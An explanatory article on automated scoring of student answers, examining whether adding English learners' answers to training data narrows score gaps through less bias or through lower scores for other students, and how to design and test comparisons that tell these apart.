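# When Adding Minority-Group Training Data Narrows a Score Gap: Telling Less Bias from Lower Scores for the Advantaged Group

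## What a score gap measures and how it differs from bias

Automated scoring uses software to grade written or spoken work, such as essays, short answers on a science test or recorded speech in a language exam. People first score a sample by hand. A statistical model learns to reproduce their scores and then scores the rest. Testing organisations like the method because human grading is slow and expensive.

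Groups of test takers often differ in their average scores and in how many of their answers are used to train the scoring model. American schools classify students who are still learning English as English language learners (ELLs, or English learners). Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, studied a California science test on which about 15% of the test takers were ELLs. A model trained mostly on other students' answers may score ELLs' answers incorrectly, and an obvious remedy is to add more ELL answers to the training data.

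When developers add work from an underrepresented minority group to a scoring model's training data, the gap between that group's average score and the advantaged group's sometimes shrinks. This may be because the model now scores the minority group's work more accurately. But the gap can also shrink because the advantaged group, meaning the one with the higher average, gets lower scores than before, or because the model has become worse at telling good work from bad.

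### How a scoring model is trained

In an invented example, thirteen-year-olds must explain why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one after both have lain on the same table all night. The scoring guide, or rubric, gives one point for the idea that both spoons are at the same temperature and one for the idea that metal carries heat away from the hand faster. A student writes: "Metal take the heat from your hand more fast so it feel cold." The answer has grammatical errors, but it includes the second idea and not the first, so a rater who follows the rubric gives it 1 out of 2.

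In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) describe the usual precautions a large testing organisation takes with human scores like that 1. Raters study annotated sample answers and must qualify before they score anything. Supervisors then monitor them by having two people score some of the same responses and by mixing in responses whose scores experts have already agreed on. The model is trained on the resulting human scores, and evaluators later measure its errors against them.

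*Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how a machine learns a similar task, sorting chat messages into categories. Raters label a portion of the messages, often 10% to 25%. Software turns each message into a list of numbers, and a model learns how those numbers relate to the raters' labels. Scoring the spoon answer works the same way. The numbers can be simple counts of words like "heat" and "hand", or they can come from a language model such as BERT, which Google trained on a large body of general text and which Guo and colleagues used. During training, the model produces a score for each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to bring that score closer to the rater's.

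Developers then test the model on answers they kept out of training. If its scores agree closely enough with the raters' scores, they use it to score new answers. The California Department of Education's *California Science Test 2024–25 Technical Report* (2026) includes criteria that AI scoring must meet to be accepted.

The target throughout is the rater's score of 1, which is only a proxy for the student's understanding of heat. If raters mark down shaky grammar on a science question, a model that fits their scores well will mark it down too. And if nearly all the training answers came from fluent writers, the model may give "take the heat from your hand more fast" a 0 because it looks unlike any answer that earned a point. Models make the most errors on half-right answers like this one. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), models agreed closely with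 humans on fully correct and fully incorrect responses, but less on those in between.

With some newer systems, the developer skips the training step and instead gives a large language model the rubric and asks for a score. Casabianca and colleagues point out that nothing explicitly ties such scores to human ratings unless the developer also fine-tunes the model (continues its training) on examples scored by humans. The question of how added minority-group data affects a score gap applies to models that learn from human scores.

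### The mean score gap and signed error

The mean score gap is the advantaged group's average score minus the minority group's. An evaluator can compute it from both the human scores and the machine scores for the same answers. Suppose raters give non-English learners an average of 1.20 on the spoon question and English learners an average of 0.80, a human gap of 0.40. If the model's averages are 1.15 and 0.65, the machine gap is 0.50, which is 0.10 points wider. Real gaps are similar in size. On the 21 California questions, the human gap ranged from about 0.29 to 0.76 points on the same scale of 0 to 2. Guo and colleagues treat the human gap as the baseline and count a machine gap as a distortion if it is significantly wider or narrower.

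A gap is the difference between two averages, so it does not show how high either average is. Averages of 1.20 and 0.80 give a gap of 0.40, and so do averages of 0.90 and 0.50.

Unlike the gap, signed error compares machine scores with human scores. It is the machine score minus the human score, averaged over a group. If the model gives the spoon answer 0 where the rater gave 1, the error on that answer is −1. In the invented averages above, the signed error is −0.05 for non-English learners and −0.15 for English learners, so the model under-scores both groups and under-scores English learners more. Signed error has to be used with other measures because errors of +1 and −1 cancel, so a group can have a signed error of zero even when the model gets many of its members' scores wrong.

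### A group difference is not in itself bias

Specialists in educational measurement distinguish a difference in results between groups from unequal scoring of equally good work. The distinction depends on the construct, meaning the knowledge and skills a test is meant to measure. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) defines a fair test as one where differences in scores come only from differences in those skills. If English learners have had less science teaching that they could follow, they may know less about heat conduction, in which case an accurate test will show a gap.

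The standard wording on score gaps and bias comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly. The 2014 edition says on page 54 that differences between groups "should trigger heightened scrutiny for possible sources of test bias", but also that "group differences in outcomes do not in themselves indicate" a biased or unfair test. One of the three associations, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), relied on this passage when campaigners asked the University of California to stop using admissions tests. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) compares faulting a test for such gaps to blaming a thermometer for global warming. The Center for Assessment's *Fairness in Educational Testing* argues more simply that if everyone had to get the same score, there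 would be no reason to give the test.

The thermometer comparison assumes an accurate instrument, but the accuracy of a newly retrained scoring model is in doubt. A score gap is therefore a reason to check the model for bias, and the first half of the passage in the *Standards* matters as much as the second.

Students of equal ability can get unequal scores because of either the question or the scoring. The question is at fault when it shows differential item functioning. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines this as candidates of equal ability from different groups having different chances of success on a question. Statisticians test for it by matching candidates on their total scores and comparing the groups' odds of success within each band. Suppose the spoon question had said "utensil", and a student who understood conduction did not know the word and wrote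 something irrelevant. The rater would be right to give the answer a 0, but that score would misrepresent the student's understanding of conduction. Scoring bias arises later, when two students write equally good answers and get different scores.

Retraining a scoring model can only affect the scoring. Hao and colleagues warn that "fairness" is used in two ways. Researchers in automated scoring often use it to mean that machine scores behave consistently across groups, while in the study of testing it means that scores have the same meaning for everybody. A model could match the human scores perfectly in both groups even if the test itself is unfair.

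Not everyone agrees that a test should be used just because it measures without bias. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, imagine a reading test that selects 80% to 90% of a district's students of colour for remedial teaching, but only 10% of its White students. They would drop the test whatever its technical quality. Their argument is about whether to use a test at all, and it can be right even when every score is accurate. Scoring bias is the narrower question of whether equally good answers get equal scores, and human scores are usually used to judge how good the answers are.

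### Accuracy, kappa and errors at a threshold

Accuracy is the share of responses for which the machine's score exactly matches the human rater's. If the two scores match on eight responses out of ten, accuracy is 80%.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also measures agreement, but it penalises large disagreements more and corrects for chance. The calculation adds up the squared differences between each answer's machine and human scores, divides that total by the total expected if the machine's scores were shuffled at random among the answers, and subtracts the result from 1. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random shuffling would give.

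Suppose human raters give ten answers three 0s, four 1s and three 2s. One model gets eight right but scores a 0 as 1 and a 2 as 1. Another also gets eight right but scores a 0 as 2 and a 2 as 0. Both have an accuracy of 80% and a signed error of zero, but the first has a QWK of 0.80 and the second 0.33.

The remaining two terms apply when a score leads to a decision. Suppose a 2 on the spoon question is the threshold for the label "proficient". A false positive is a response that the model wrongly places at or above the threshold, as when the rater gave 1 and the model gives 2. A false negative is a response that the model wrongly places below it, as when the rater gave 2 and the model gives 1.

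### Two different things called "the gap"

Each of these measures can be calculated separately for each group. The performance gap is the difference between groups in how accurately the model scores them. People also call this "the gap", so readers can easily mistake a claim about it for a claim about the mean score gap. A model can score both groups equally accurately even when the mean score gap is 0.40, and it can score very inaccurately even when that gap is zero.

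Loukina and colleagues deliberately made one of their simulated models terrible by giving it a random number as its only input. They compared its scores with human scores, from 1 to 4, for spoken answers in an English test by speakers of six native languages. The human scores averaged 3.35 for German speakers and 2.29 for Japanese speakers, a gap of more than a point. The model's scores had no correlation with the human ones. Such a model gives every group about the same average, so the mean score gap nearly disappears. But when both sets of scores were put on a common scale, the model's scores averaged 0.78 standard deviations below the human scores for German speakers and 0.63 above them for Japanese speakers. An evaluator who looked only at the mean score gap would have picked this as the fairest model available.

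For real systems, they proposed three separate checks: whether scores are equally accurate across groups, whether signed errors differ between groups, and whether people with the same human score get different machine scores depending on their group. Researchers still use all three, for instance in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) and in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), which applies them to a French exam.

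The two gaps can also differ in a model that works reasonably well. Ch'ng and Chua (2026), in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, trained two versions of an essay-scoring model on a public collection of about 24,000 student essays with scores from 1 to 6. One version received the essay and its prompt, and the other also received labels for the student's gender, race or ethnicity, disability, family income and English-learner status.

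| | Human scores | Model without labels | Model with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, non-English learners | 3.03 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Average, English learners | 2.51 | 2.65 | 2.82 |
| Mean score gap | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Signed error, non-English learners | | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Signed error, English learners | | +0.14 | +0.31 |
| QWK, all essays | | 0.727 | 0.656 |

With the labels, the machine gap narrowed from 0.49 to 0.45, further from the human gap of 0.52. Over-scoring roughly doubled in both groups and grew more for English learners, so the difference between the groups' signed errors rose from 0.03, which was not statistically significant, to 0.07, which was. Agreement with the raters also fell, though it was still within the lower end of the QWK range of 0.61 to 0.85 that Ch'ng and Chua cite for pairs of human raters. The labels therefore narrowed the mean score gap but made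 the scoring less equal by signed error and less accurate by QWK.

That experiment varied the information the model received about each student, whereas Guo and colleagues varied the mix of students in the training data. When they had few answers to train on, having more English learners in the data was associated with a narrower gap in machine scores. They wrote that they could not tell whether this reflected less bias or something else, such as lower scores for non-English learners.

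The spoon question shows why the gap alone could not be used to determine how each group's scores changed. The machine averages were 1.15 for non-English learners and 0.65 for English learners. Developers add English learners' answers and retrain the model, and the machine gap falls from 0.50 to 0.40, matching the human gap. Perhaps English learners gained 0.10 points. Perhaps non-English learners lost 0.10 points, in which case the model now under-scores both groups by 0.15. Both averages may also have risen, as they did with the essays, or fallen, by different amounts. All of these changes would produce the same 0.40 gap.

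## The science-test study that found a narrower gap

Guo and colleagues encountered the same problem in real scores when they studied whether having too few English learners' answers in the training data biases a scoring model. With thousands of training answers, changing the share from English learners made no detectable difference. The gap narrowed only when they had about 200 answers per question from English learners.

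### Four training mixes and three amounts of data

The study covers 21 questions that middle-school students answered in writing. For each question, Guo and colleagues trained BERT on four different sets of answers: one only from English learners, one only from non-English learners, a natural mix with the two groups in their real-world proportions, and a balanced set with equal numbers from each. A testing organisation is unlikely to train on one group alone, but the single-group sets show what happens at the extremes. The practical choice is between the natural mix and the balanced set. Unless the whole training set grows, the balanced set also has fewer answers from non-English learners than the natural mix.

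The questions fell into three sets, with about 30,000, 1,000 or 200 English learners' answers available per question. The smallest number is close to what a testing programme has when it builds a model for a new question. According to the California Department of Education, raters usually score a sample of 2,000 answers to each new question on its fifth- and eighth-grade science tests, and developers use those scores to build the AI model. If about 15% of the students are English learners, that sample contains roughly 300 of their answers, and developers must keep some of them back for testing. These models matter because software scored all 25 of the written-answer questions that counted towards students' results in 2024–25.

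Guo and colleagues tested for what they call bias by using a Friedman test to compare the four models' accuracy. The test ranks the models on each question and checks whether some rank high more consistently than expected by chance. They tested for distorted disparities by comparing each model's mean score gap with the human gap.

Their test for bias is weaker than it sounds because it compares models' overall accuracy, not their accuracy for each group. If 15% of the test answers come from English learners, a model with an overall accuracy of 0.761 could be right on 76.1% of answers in both groups, or on 80% of other students' answers and 54% of English learners'. Two models with the same overall accuracy can therefore have very different performance gaps. Guo and colleagues concluded that there was no bias when the training set was large enough, but they had shown only that changing the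 training mix did not detectably change overall accuracy.

### Results with about 200 English learners' answers

In the small set, the three mixes that include English learners gave these averages:

| Source of the scores | Mean score gap | Difference from the human gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.490 | | |
| Model, natural mix | 0.466 | −0.024 | 0.761 |
| Model, balanced mix | 0.373 | −0.117 | 0.764 |
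| Model, English learners only | 0.143 | −0.347 | 0.539 |

The model trained only on English learners had by far the smallest gap, but it gave the wrong score to 46% of the answers. Its narrow gap is poor evidence of fairness, for the same reason that the gap of Loukina and colleagues' random-number model was. On at least one question its gap was 0.0000. A model that gave every answer the same score would produce that gap, though two averages can also be equal by chance.

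So little training data makes such a collapse plausible. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same test, found that about 60% of the questions with this amount of data had ten or fewer English learners' answers with the top score of 2. A model trained on so few 2s may hardly ever award one, even to a non-English learner who has earned it.

The balanced model is harder to judge. Its gap was 0.093 points narrower than the natural model's, and its accuracy was practically the same, so a loss of accuracy does not explain the narrower gap. The doubt that Guo and colleagues expressed about their narrower gaps therefore matters most for this model.

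The gaps alone give part of the answer. A machine gap minus the human gap equals the advantaged group's signed error minus the minority group's. The balanced model's gap was 0.117 points below the raters', so its signed error was on average 0.117 points higher for English learners than for non-English learners. For the natural mix, the difference was only 0.024. If the human scores are correct, the balanced mix made the scoring less equal between the groups, whichever group's scores had moved. It could have made the scoring fairer only if the raters had under-scored English learners. The study cannot check whether they did, because it uses the human gap as its baseline.

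Guo and colleagues report neither the average score nor the accuracy for each group, so each group's signed error is unknown. A difference of 0.117 could mean that the model over-scores English learners by 0.117 and scores the others correctly on average, or that it scores English learners correctly on average and under-scores everyone else by 0.117.

Overall accuracy rules out one possibility. Suppose that the whole 0.093-point fall between the natural and balanced models came from non-English learners, and that each affected student lost one point on an answer that the natural model had scored correctly. The balanced model would then be wrong on an extra 9.3% of their answers. If non-English learners wrote 85% of the test answers, overall accuracy would drop by about 0.08, but it rose by 0.003.

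The published figures are consistent with either lower scores for non-English learners or higher scores for English learners. The natural model may have scored some non-English learners' answers a point too high, and the balanced model may have corrected those scores while scoring a similar number of their other answers a point too low. If each change affected 5% of non-English learners' answers, their average score would fall by 0.10 but their accuracy would not change. Higher scores for English learners would also be hard to detect in overall accuracy, because they wrote 15% of the answers. Even if every added point corrected an error, a 0.093 rise in their average score would raise overall accuracy by only 0.014.

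### What the significance tests could detect

The abstract and the methods section give different question counts for two of the three sets. According to the abstract, which Guo and colleagues kept in the published version, ten questions had about 30,000 English learners' answers, five had about 1,000 and six had about 200. The methods section gives six questions with about 30,000 answers and ten with about 200. The reported p-values show that the methods section is right.

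A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The study's p-values are consistent with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each question, this test takes the difference between two measurements, here the model's gap and the human gap. It ranks these differences by size, ignoring sign, then compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones.

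If the model has no real effect on the gap, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so six questions have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of plus and minus. The exact p-value is the share of patterns at least as extreme as the observed one in either direction, so it is a multiple of 2/64, or 1/32. For five questions it is a multiple of 1/16, and for ten, 1/512. The p-values that Guo and colleagues report are multiples of 1/32 in the large set, 1/16 in the middle set and 1/512 in the small set. The small set's effect size of 0.822 also suggests ten questions, since it equals a test statistic of 2.599 divided by the square root of ten.

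The corrected count matters most for the reassuring results. With five questions, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, when all five differences are in the same direction. GraphPad's *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value* explains this and concludes that the test has "zero power" with five or fewer pairs. Even if a model had halved the gap on every question in the middle set, the difference would not have counted as significant. This test therefore doesn't support the finding that 1,000 English learners' answers are enough to avoid a distorted gap.

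The large set had only a slightly better chance of producing a statistically significant result. With six questions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, and a single question that goes against the trend raises it to at least 0.0625. Any correction for testing several models at once would remove even that chance, because multiplying 0.031 by four gives 0.125. *Effects of spaced k-mers on alignment-free genotyping*, a genetics paper, had the same limit. With nine pairs of results and 24 tests, the smallest p-value that a standard correction would allow was 0.096.

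Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn that a non-significant result may mean either that there is no effect or that there are too few data to detect one. They advise reporting effect sizes along with p-values. With 30,000 English learners' answers to a question, a researcher can measure the gap on it very precisely, so for the large set, the sizes of the differences are better evidence than the p-values.

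Even then, the finding may not hold for other tests and other scoring systems. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) evaluated eleven AI-based approaches in physics and reached a much less reassuring conclusion. Students with weak language skills are not quite the same group as English learners, but AI scoring could underestimate what either group understands.

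In the small set, Guo and colleagues tested the balanced and natural models separately against the raters, but did not test the two models' gaps against each other. Makin and Orban de Xivry list this among the ten mistakes they describe. In their example, two groups of 20 people have almost identical correlations between two variables, but the correlation is significant in only one group. Similarly, one model's gap may differ significantly from the human gap while the other's does not, even if the two models do not differ significantly from each other.

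A researcher could easily test this directly by subtracting the balanced model's gap from the natural model's for each of the ten questions and applying the Wilcoxon test to the ten differences. Ten questions are enough, because the p-value falls below 0.05 if the ranks of the questions that go against the trend add up to no more than 8 out of a total of 55. A significant result would show that the mix had changed the gap, but not which group's scores had moved.

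The 0.093-point difference also comes from a small number of answers. The reported accuracies are consistent with test sets of about 180 answers per question. If 15% of those came from English learners, each question had about 27 of their answers, and one extra point on one answer would raise the group's average by 0.037. Two or three extra points per question for English learners, or about 14 fewer points across the roughly 153 answers from students who weren't English learners, would be enough to explain the entire difference between the balanced and natural models.

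### An earlier study of boys' and girls' scores

Some of the same researchers had already used this design to study gender. *AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness* (Latif, Zhai and Liu, 2023) used six high-school science questions. One asks whether a falling weight that turns a paddle in an insulated container of water will warm the water, and why. For each question, the researchers trained one model on boys' answers, one on girls' answers and one on both, first using BERT and then GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. Girls scored higher on average, so they were the advantaged group in the sense used here.

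Latif and colleagues measured accuracy, the mean score gap and equalized odds, a criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A model satisfies equalized odds if, among people with the same true outcome, its predictions do not depend on their group. In scoring, the human score takes the place of the true outcome. Among answers that raters gave a 2, boys' and girls' answers should be equally likely to get a 2 from the machine, and the same goes for every other score. The two groups can still have different average scores, since raters may have given more 2s to one group.

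With a single threshold, the condition compares two rates across the groups. Suppose raters placed 100 boys' answers and 100 girls' answers at the top level, and the model placed 80 of those boys' answers and 87 of those girls' answers there too. The true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.87, a difference of 0.07. Suppose the model also wrongly placed 5% of the boys' lower-scoring answers and 9% of the girls' at the top level. The false positive rates then differ by 0.04. Latif and colleagues report the larger difference, here 0.07. Zero means that both rates are the same for boys and girls at the threshold.

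| Source of the scores | Mean score gap, girls minus boys | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.096 | |
| BERT, both genders | 0.108 | 0.042 |
| BERT, boys only | 0.074 | 0.107 |
| BERT, girls only | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| GPT-3.5, both genders | 0.115 | 0.061 |
| GPT-3.5, boys only | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| GPT-3.5, girls only | 0.081 | 0.074 |

Both single-gender BERT models had narrower gaps than the raters but worse equalized odds than the mixed model. Ranking the BERT models by gap size would have put the mixed model last, although its errors were the most evenly distributed. The GPT-3.5 results agree only in part, because the model trained on boys' answers had the widest gap of all. None of the six models met Latif and colleagues' standard for a fair model, a difference below 0.01.

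The abstract describes the gaps the other way round, with mixed training producing smaller gaps than the human scores and single-gender training producing larger ones. A likely cause is the minus sign. Latif and colleagues subtracted the girls' average from the boys', so the human gap is −0.0957 and the mixed BERT model's is −0.1078, which is a lower number but a wider gap. Some of the other figures are also inconsistent. For example, the reported difference between the human gap and that of the BERT model trained on boys is 0.034, but the two reported averages differ by 0.022.

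A model that gave every answer the same score would have an equalized odds difference of zero, because its predictions would not depend on the group or on anything else. Equalized odds is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. Latif and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the mixed and single-gender models, but with only six questions, their test had little power to detect one.

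The models also differed in how much training data they had. The mixed models learned from roughly 910 to 1,150 answers per question, the girls-only models from about 450 to 480, and the boys-only models from about 340 to 360. The mixed models' better equalized odds may have come from including both genders, or simply from having roughly two or more times as many answers.

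## Setting up a comparison that can separate the explanations

For each question, Guo and colleagues cut all four training sets to the number of answers they had from English learners. The amount of data therefore cannot explain the differences between their models, though it might in the gender study. But with the total fixed, each added answer from an English learner replaces one from another student, and losing those answers could itself change the scores.

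### Adding answers or replacing them

Suppose the developers of the spoon question train a model on 200 answers. The natural mix has 170 answers from non-English learners and 30 from English learners, and a balanced set has 100 from each. Switching to the balanced set adds 70 answers from English learners and removes 70 from non-English learners. If the model then scores non-English learners worse, it may simply have been trained on too few of their answers.

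Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that shows the difference between adding and replacing. A model's error on a group is roughly

error ≈ a / n_g^p + b / n^q + c

where n_g is the number of training examples from that group, n is the total number from all groups, and the other letters are constants to estimate from the data. If developers replace answers, n stays at 200 while n_g for non-English learners falls from 170 to 100, so the first term grows. If they add answers instead, n_g stays at 170 and n rises, so the error should stay the same or shrink.

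How much the lost answers matter depends on p. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to photographs of animals and vehicles, p was about 0.5, so a cut from 170 to 100 makes the first term 30% larger. For star ratings of book reviews, p was below 0.08, and the same cut would make the term at most 4% larger. But they fitted the review data with at least 2,500 reviews per group, and a model with 100 answers may behave differently. The formula also can't represent harm from added data, such as English learners' answers making the model worse at scoring other students, because a and b are never negative.

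Replacement experiments have had equally mixed results. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, kept the size of the training set fixed and raised one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, with nine runs at each step. A model that read chest X-rays was as accurate on older patients when it had trained on none of their images as when it had trained only on theirs. A model that classified skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. An evaluator therefore can't assume that replacement will lower the advantaged group's scores or leave them unchanged.

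A replacement design suits developers who can pay raters to score 2,000 answers and are deciding whose to include, while an addition design suits those paying for an extra batch from English learners. A few mixes between the natural one and an equal split are also worth testing, since equal numbers are not always the best use of a fixed budget. In three test cases, *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) found that another way of changing the mix improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards balance. These were the cases where the two approaches differed most, so they do not show how often this happens.

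### Control arms

Even if developers only add answers, the new model's training set differs from the old one's in several ways. It is bigger, a higher share of its answers come from English learners, and its average score is lower because English learners score lower on average. Control arms are extra models, each trained on a set with only some of these differences.

The table gives six training sets for the spoon question. The last column assumes that human scores average 1.20 for non-English learners and 0.80 for English learners, as before.

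| Training set | Non-English learners | English learners | Total | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 170 | 30 | 200 | 1.14 |
| Replacement | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 170 | 100 | 270 | 1.05 |
| Extra non-English learners | 240 | 30 | 270 | 1.16 |
| Extra English learners, matched scores | 170 | 100 | 270 | 1.16 |
| Extra non-English learners, low scores | 240 | 30 | 270 | 1.05 |

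The replacement and addition sets contain the same 100 answers from English learners. They differ only in the 70 answers from non-English learners that replacement removes. If non-English learners' scores fall under replacement but not under addition, removing those 70 answers is the likely cause.

The set with 70 extra answers from students who are not English learners tests whether more data of any kind would have had the same effect. A model trained on 200 answers is usually poor, and almost any 70 more will improve it. If the gap narrows as much with these answers as with English learners' answers, the narrowing has nothing to do with who wrote the added answers.

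In the matched set, the 70 extra English learners' answers have the same proportions of 0s, 1s and 2s as the non-English learners' answers. This tests whether the model gives lower scores only because low scores were common in training. When a model is uncertain about an answer, it tends to predict scores that were common in training, so adding many 0s can lower everyone's scores, even for answers that look nothing like the new ones. If non-English learners' scores fall in the addition arm but not in the matched arm, the low training scores probably caused the drop.

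Matching is often impossible on a new question because so few English learners have earned a 2, the top score. If 45% of non-English learners' answers got a 2, the matched set would need about 32 of its 70 answers to be 2s. The English learners who wrote those answers may also be more fluent than the rest, in which case matching changes the language of the added answers as well as their scores. The last set in the table avoids both problems by adding 70 answers from non-English learners, chosen to have the English learners' lower scores. It has the same size and average score as the unmatched set of English learners' answers, so any difference between the two models comes from who wrote the extra answers.

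### One test set for every model

The evaluator should set aside a sample of human-scored answers before training any model, then have every trained model score the whole sample. If two models score different answers, some of the difference between their score gaps will come from the answers rather than the models.

The test set should keep the natural mix of students even when the training mix changes. Suppose a model is right on 60% of English learners' answers and 80% of other students' answers. Its overall accuracy is 77% if English learners wrote 15% of the test answers and 70% if they wrote half. An evaluator who rebalanced the test set along with the training set would see overall accuracy fall seven points even if the model's accuracy on each group stayed the same. Guo and colleagues correctly tested every model on the natural mix.

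A natural mix may include too few English learners for separate analysis. The evaluator can then score an additional random sample of their answers and use it only for the group results. For overall figures, the evaluator should weight each group's result by its real share, here 0.85 and 0.15. The additional answers also have to come from the students whom the model will score. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) advises auditors who cannot sample that population at random to limit their conclusions to the population they did sample. For instance, an evaluator could learn little about English learners across California from extra answers collected in one district with a large newcomer programme.

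### Repeating the training with different seeds

Training a model involves chance, and the results depend partly on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. When developers fine-tune a model like BERT, the seed determines the starting weights of its final layer and the order in which it sees the training answers. Two runs with the same data but different seeds therefore produce different models.

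These models usually have similar overall accuracy, but they can differ widely in how they treat groups. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a study of software that detects toxic comments, changing only the seed of one language model kept its balanced accuracy between 0.79 and 0.80, while a measure of group disparity ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Depending on the seed, the same model was among the best or the worst in the study at combining accuracy with fairness.

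In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied why group fairness varies between training runs by training a small network 50 times under each of several conditions. Fairness varied little when only the starting weights changed, but it varied a lot when the order of the data changed, mainly because predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable. English learners are under-represented in the natural mix, so their scores may vary between runs even with the same data.

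The clearest recent measurements come from speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech model with six random seeds and measured its word error rate, roughly the proportion of words it got wrong. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds. The usual 95% confidence interval from a single run, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

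A larger test set does not remove the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded a test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the interval around their disparity measure became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. More varied training data reduced the spread without removing it. A scoring model trained on 200 answers probably has a relatively large spread, since *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that seeds mattered most on small datasets.

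Guo and colleagues mention no repeated runs, so some of the difference between their natural and balanced models could come from the seed. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that a difference between two single runs should exceed 2.77 times the standard deviation between seeds. (The 2.77 is 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence, times the square root of 2, because both runs vary.) If the gap on the spoon question has a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, the gaps from two single runs would have to differ by more than 0.083. With five runs of each model, the average gaps would have to differ by more than 0.037.

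There is no standard number of runs. Ginjala and colleagues calculated that the number needed ranged from one to 94 depending on the measure, and they warn that these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Five runs per training set is a reasonable start. The evaluator can then calculate the spread and add runs if it is large. Six training sets with five seeds each make 30 models per question, which is practical for a model as small as BERT. If more English learners' answers are available than a training set needs, each run should also use a new random selection of them, so that the result doesn't depend on 70 particular answers. The evaluator should report every run, since picking the seed with the narrowest gap would bring back the original problem.

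### How much the gap can change by chance

The choice of test answers adds a second source of chance. Suppose the old and new models both score the same 40 answers from English learners and 300 from non-English learners. Suppose also that the change in score, new minus old, has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. This would happen if a quarter of the answers moved by one point, half of them up and half down.

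The change in the gap is the average change for non-English learners minus the average change for English learners. Its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from one test sample to another, is

√(0.5² / 300 + 0.5² / 40) = √(0.00083 + 0.00625) ≈ 0.084

If the gap on this question narrows by 0.09, the 95% confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 0.255 to a widening of about 0.075. That narrowing is slightly larger than one standard error and could easily be noise. This calculation treats the two models as fixed, so accounting for variation between seeds would widen the interval.

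Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the 40 English learners. Doubling their number to 80 would reduce the standard error from 0.084 to 0.063, while doubling the other group to 600 would reduce it only to 0.082. Singh and colleagues recommend dividing a test sample between groups in proportion to their standard deviations, which here means equal numbers. By their formula, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.09 needs about 970 test answers if half come from English learners. With the natural mix, the evaluator needs about 1,900, including 285 from English learners.

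Results from several questions can also be averaged. If ten questions each have a standard error of 0.084 and independent errors, the average change has a standard error of 0.027, and an average narrowing of 0.09 would be hard to attribute to chance. If the same students answered several of the questions, the errors may not be independent, and the true standard error of the average would probably be higher.

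### The paired bootstrap

The formula above works for averages, but standard errors for QWK and many other measures are harder to calculate. The bootstrap estimates them by resampling the test answers. For the spoon question, a computer draws 40 answers at random from the 40 by English learners, putting each back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the 300 answers from non-English learners. It then calculates both models' gaps on this sample and records the difference between them. After several thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the recorded differences is a 95% confidence interval.

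The bootstrap is paired because each sampled answer keeps its scores from both models. Hard answers that both models get wrong then affect the two gaps equally and largely cancel out in the difference between them. If some students wrote several answers, the bootstrap should sample students and include all of each sampled student's answers.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) extended the method to cover seeds by resampling the training runs along with the test examples in each repetition. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 models for each and a test based on 60 occupations. One method appeared to reduce bias more. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the models, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. An analyst who ignored the choice of occupations would have reported a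 clear improvement on weak evidence.

To compare training mixes this way, the evaluator should use the same resampled answers for both models but draw each model's runs separately. Sharing a seed doesn't make two runs comparable when their training sets differ, because the models are still trained on different answers in a different order.

Resampling adds no new information to the sample. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small groups. If only three English learners in the test set earned a 2, every bootstrap sample of that group contains only those three answers, in varying proportions. Five seeds also give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs.

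### Showing that nothing important changed

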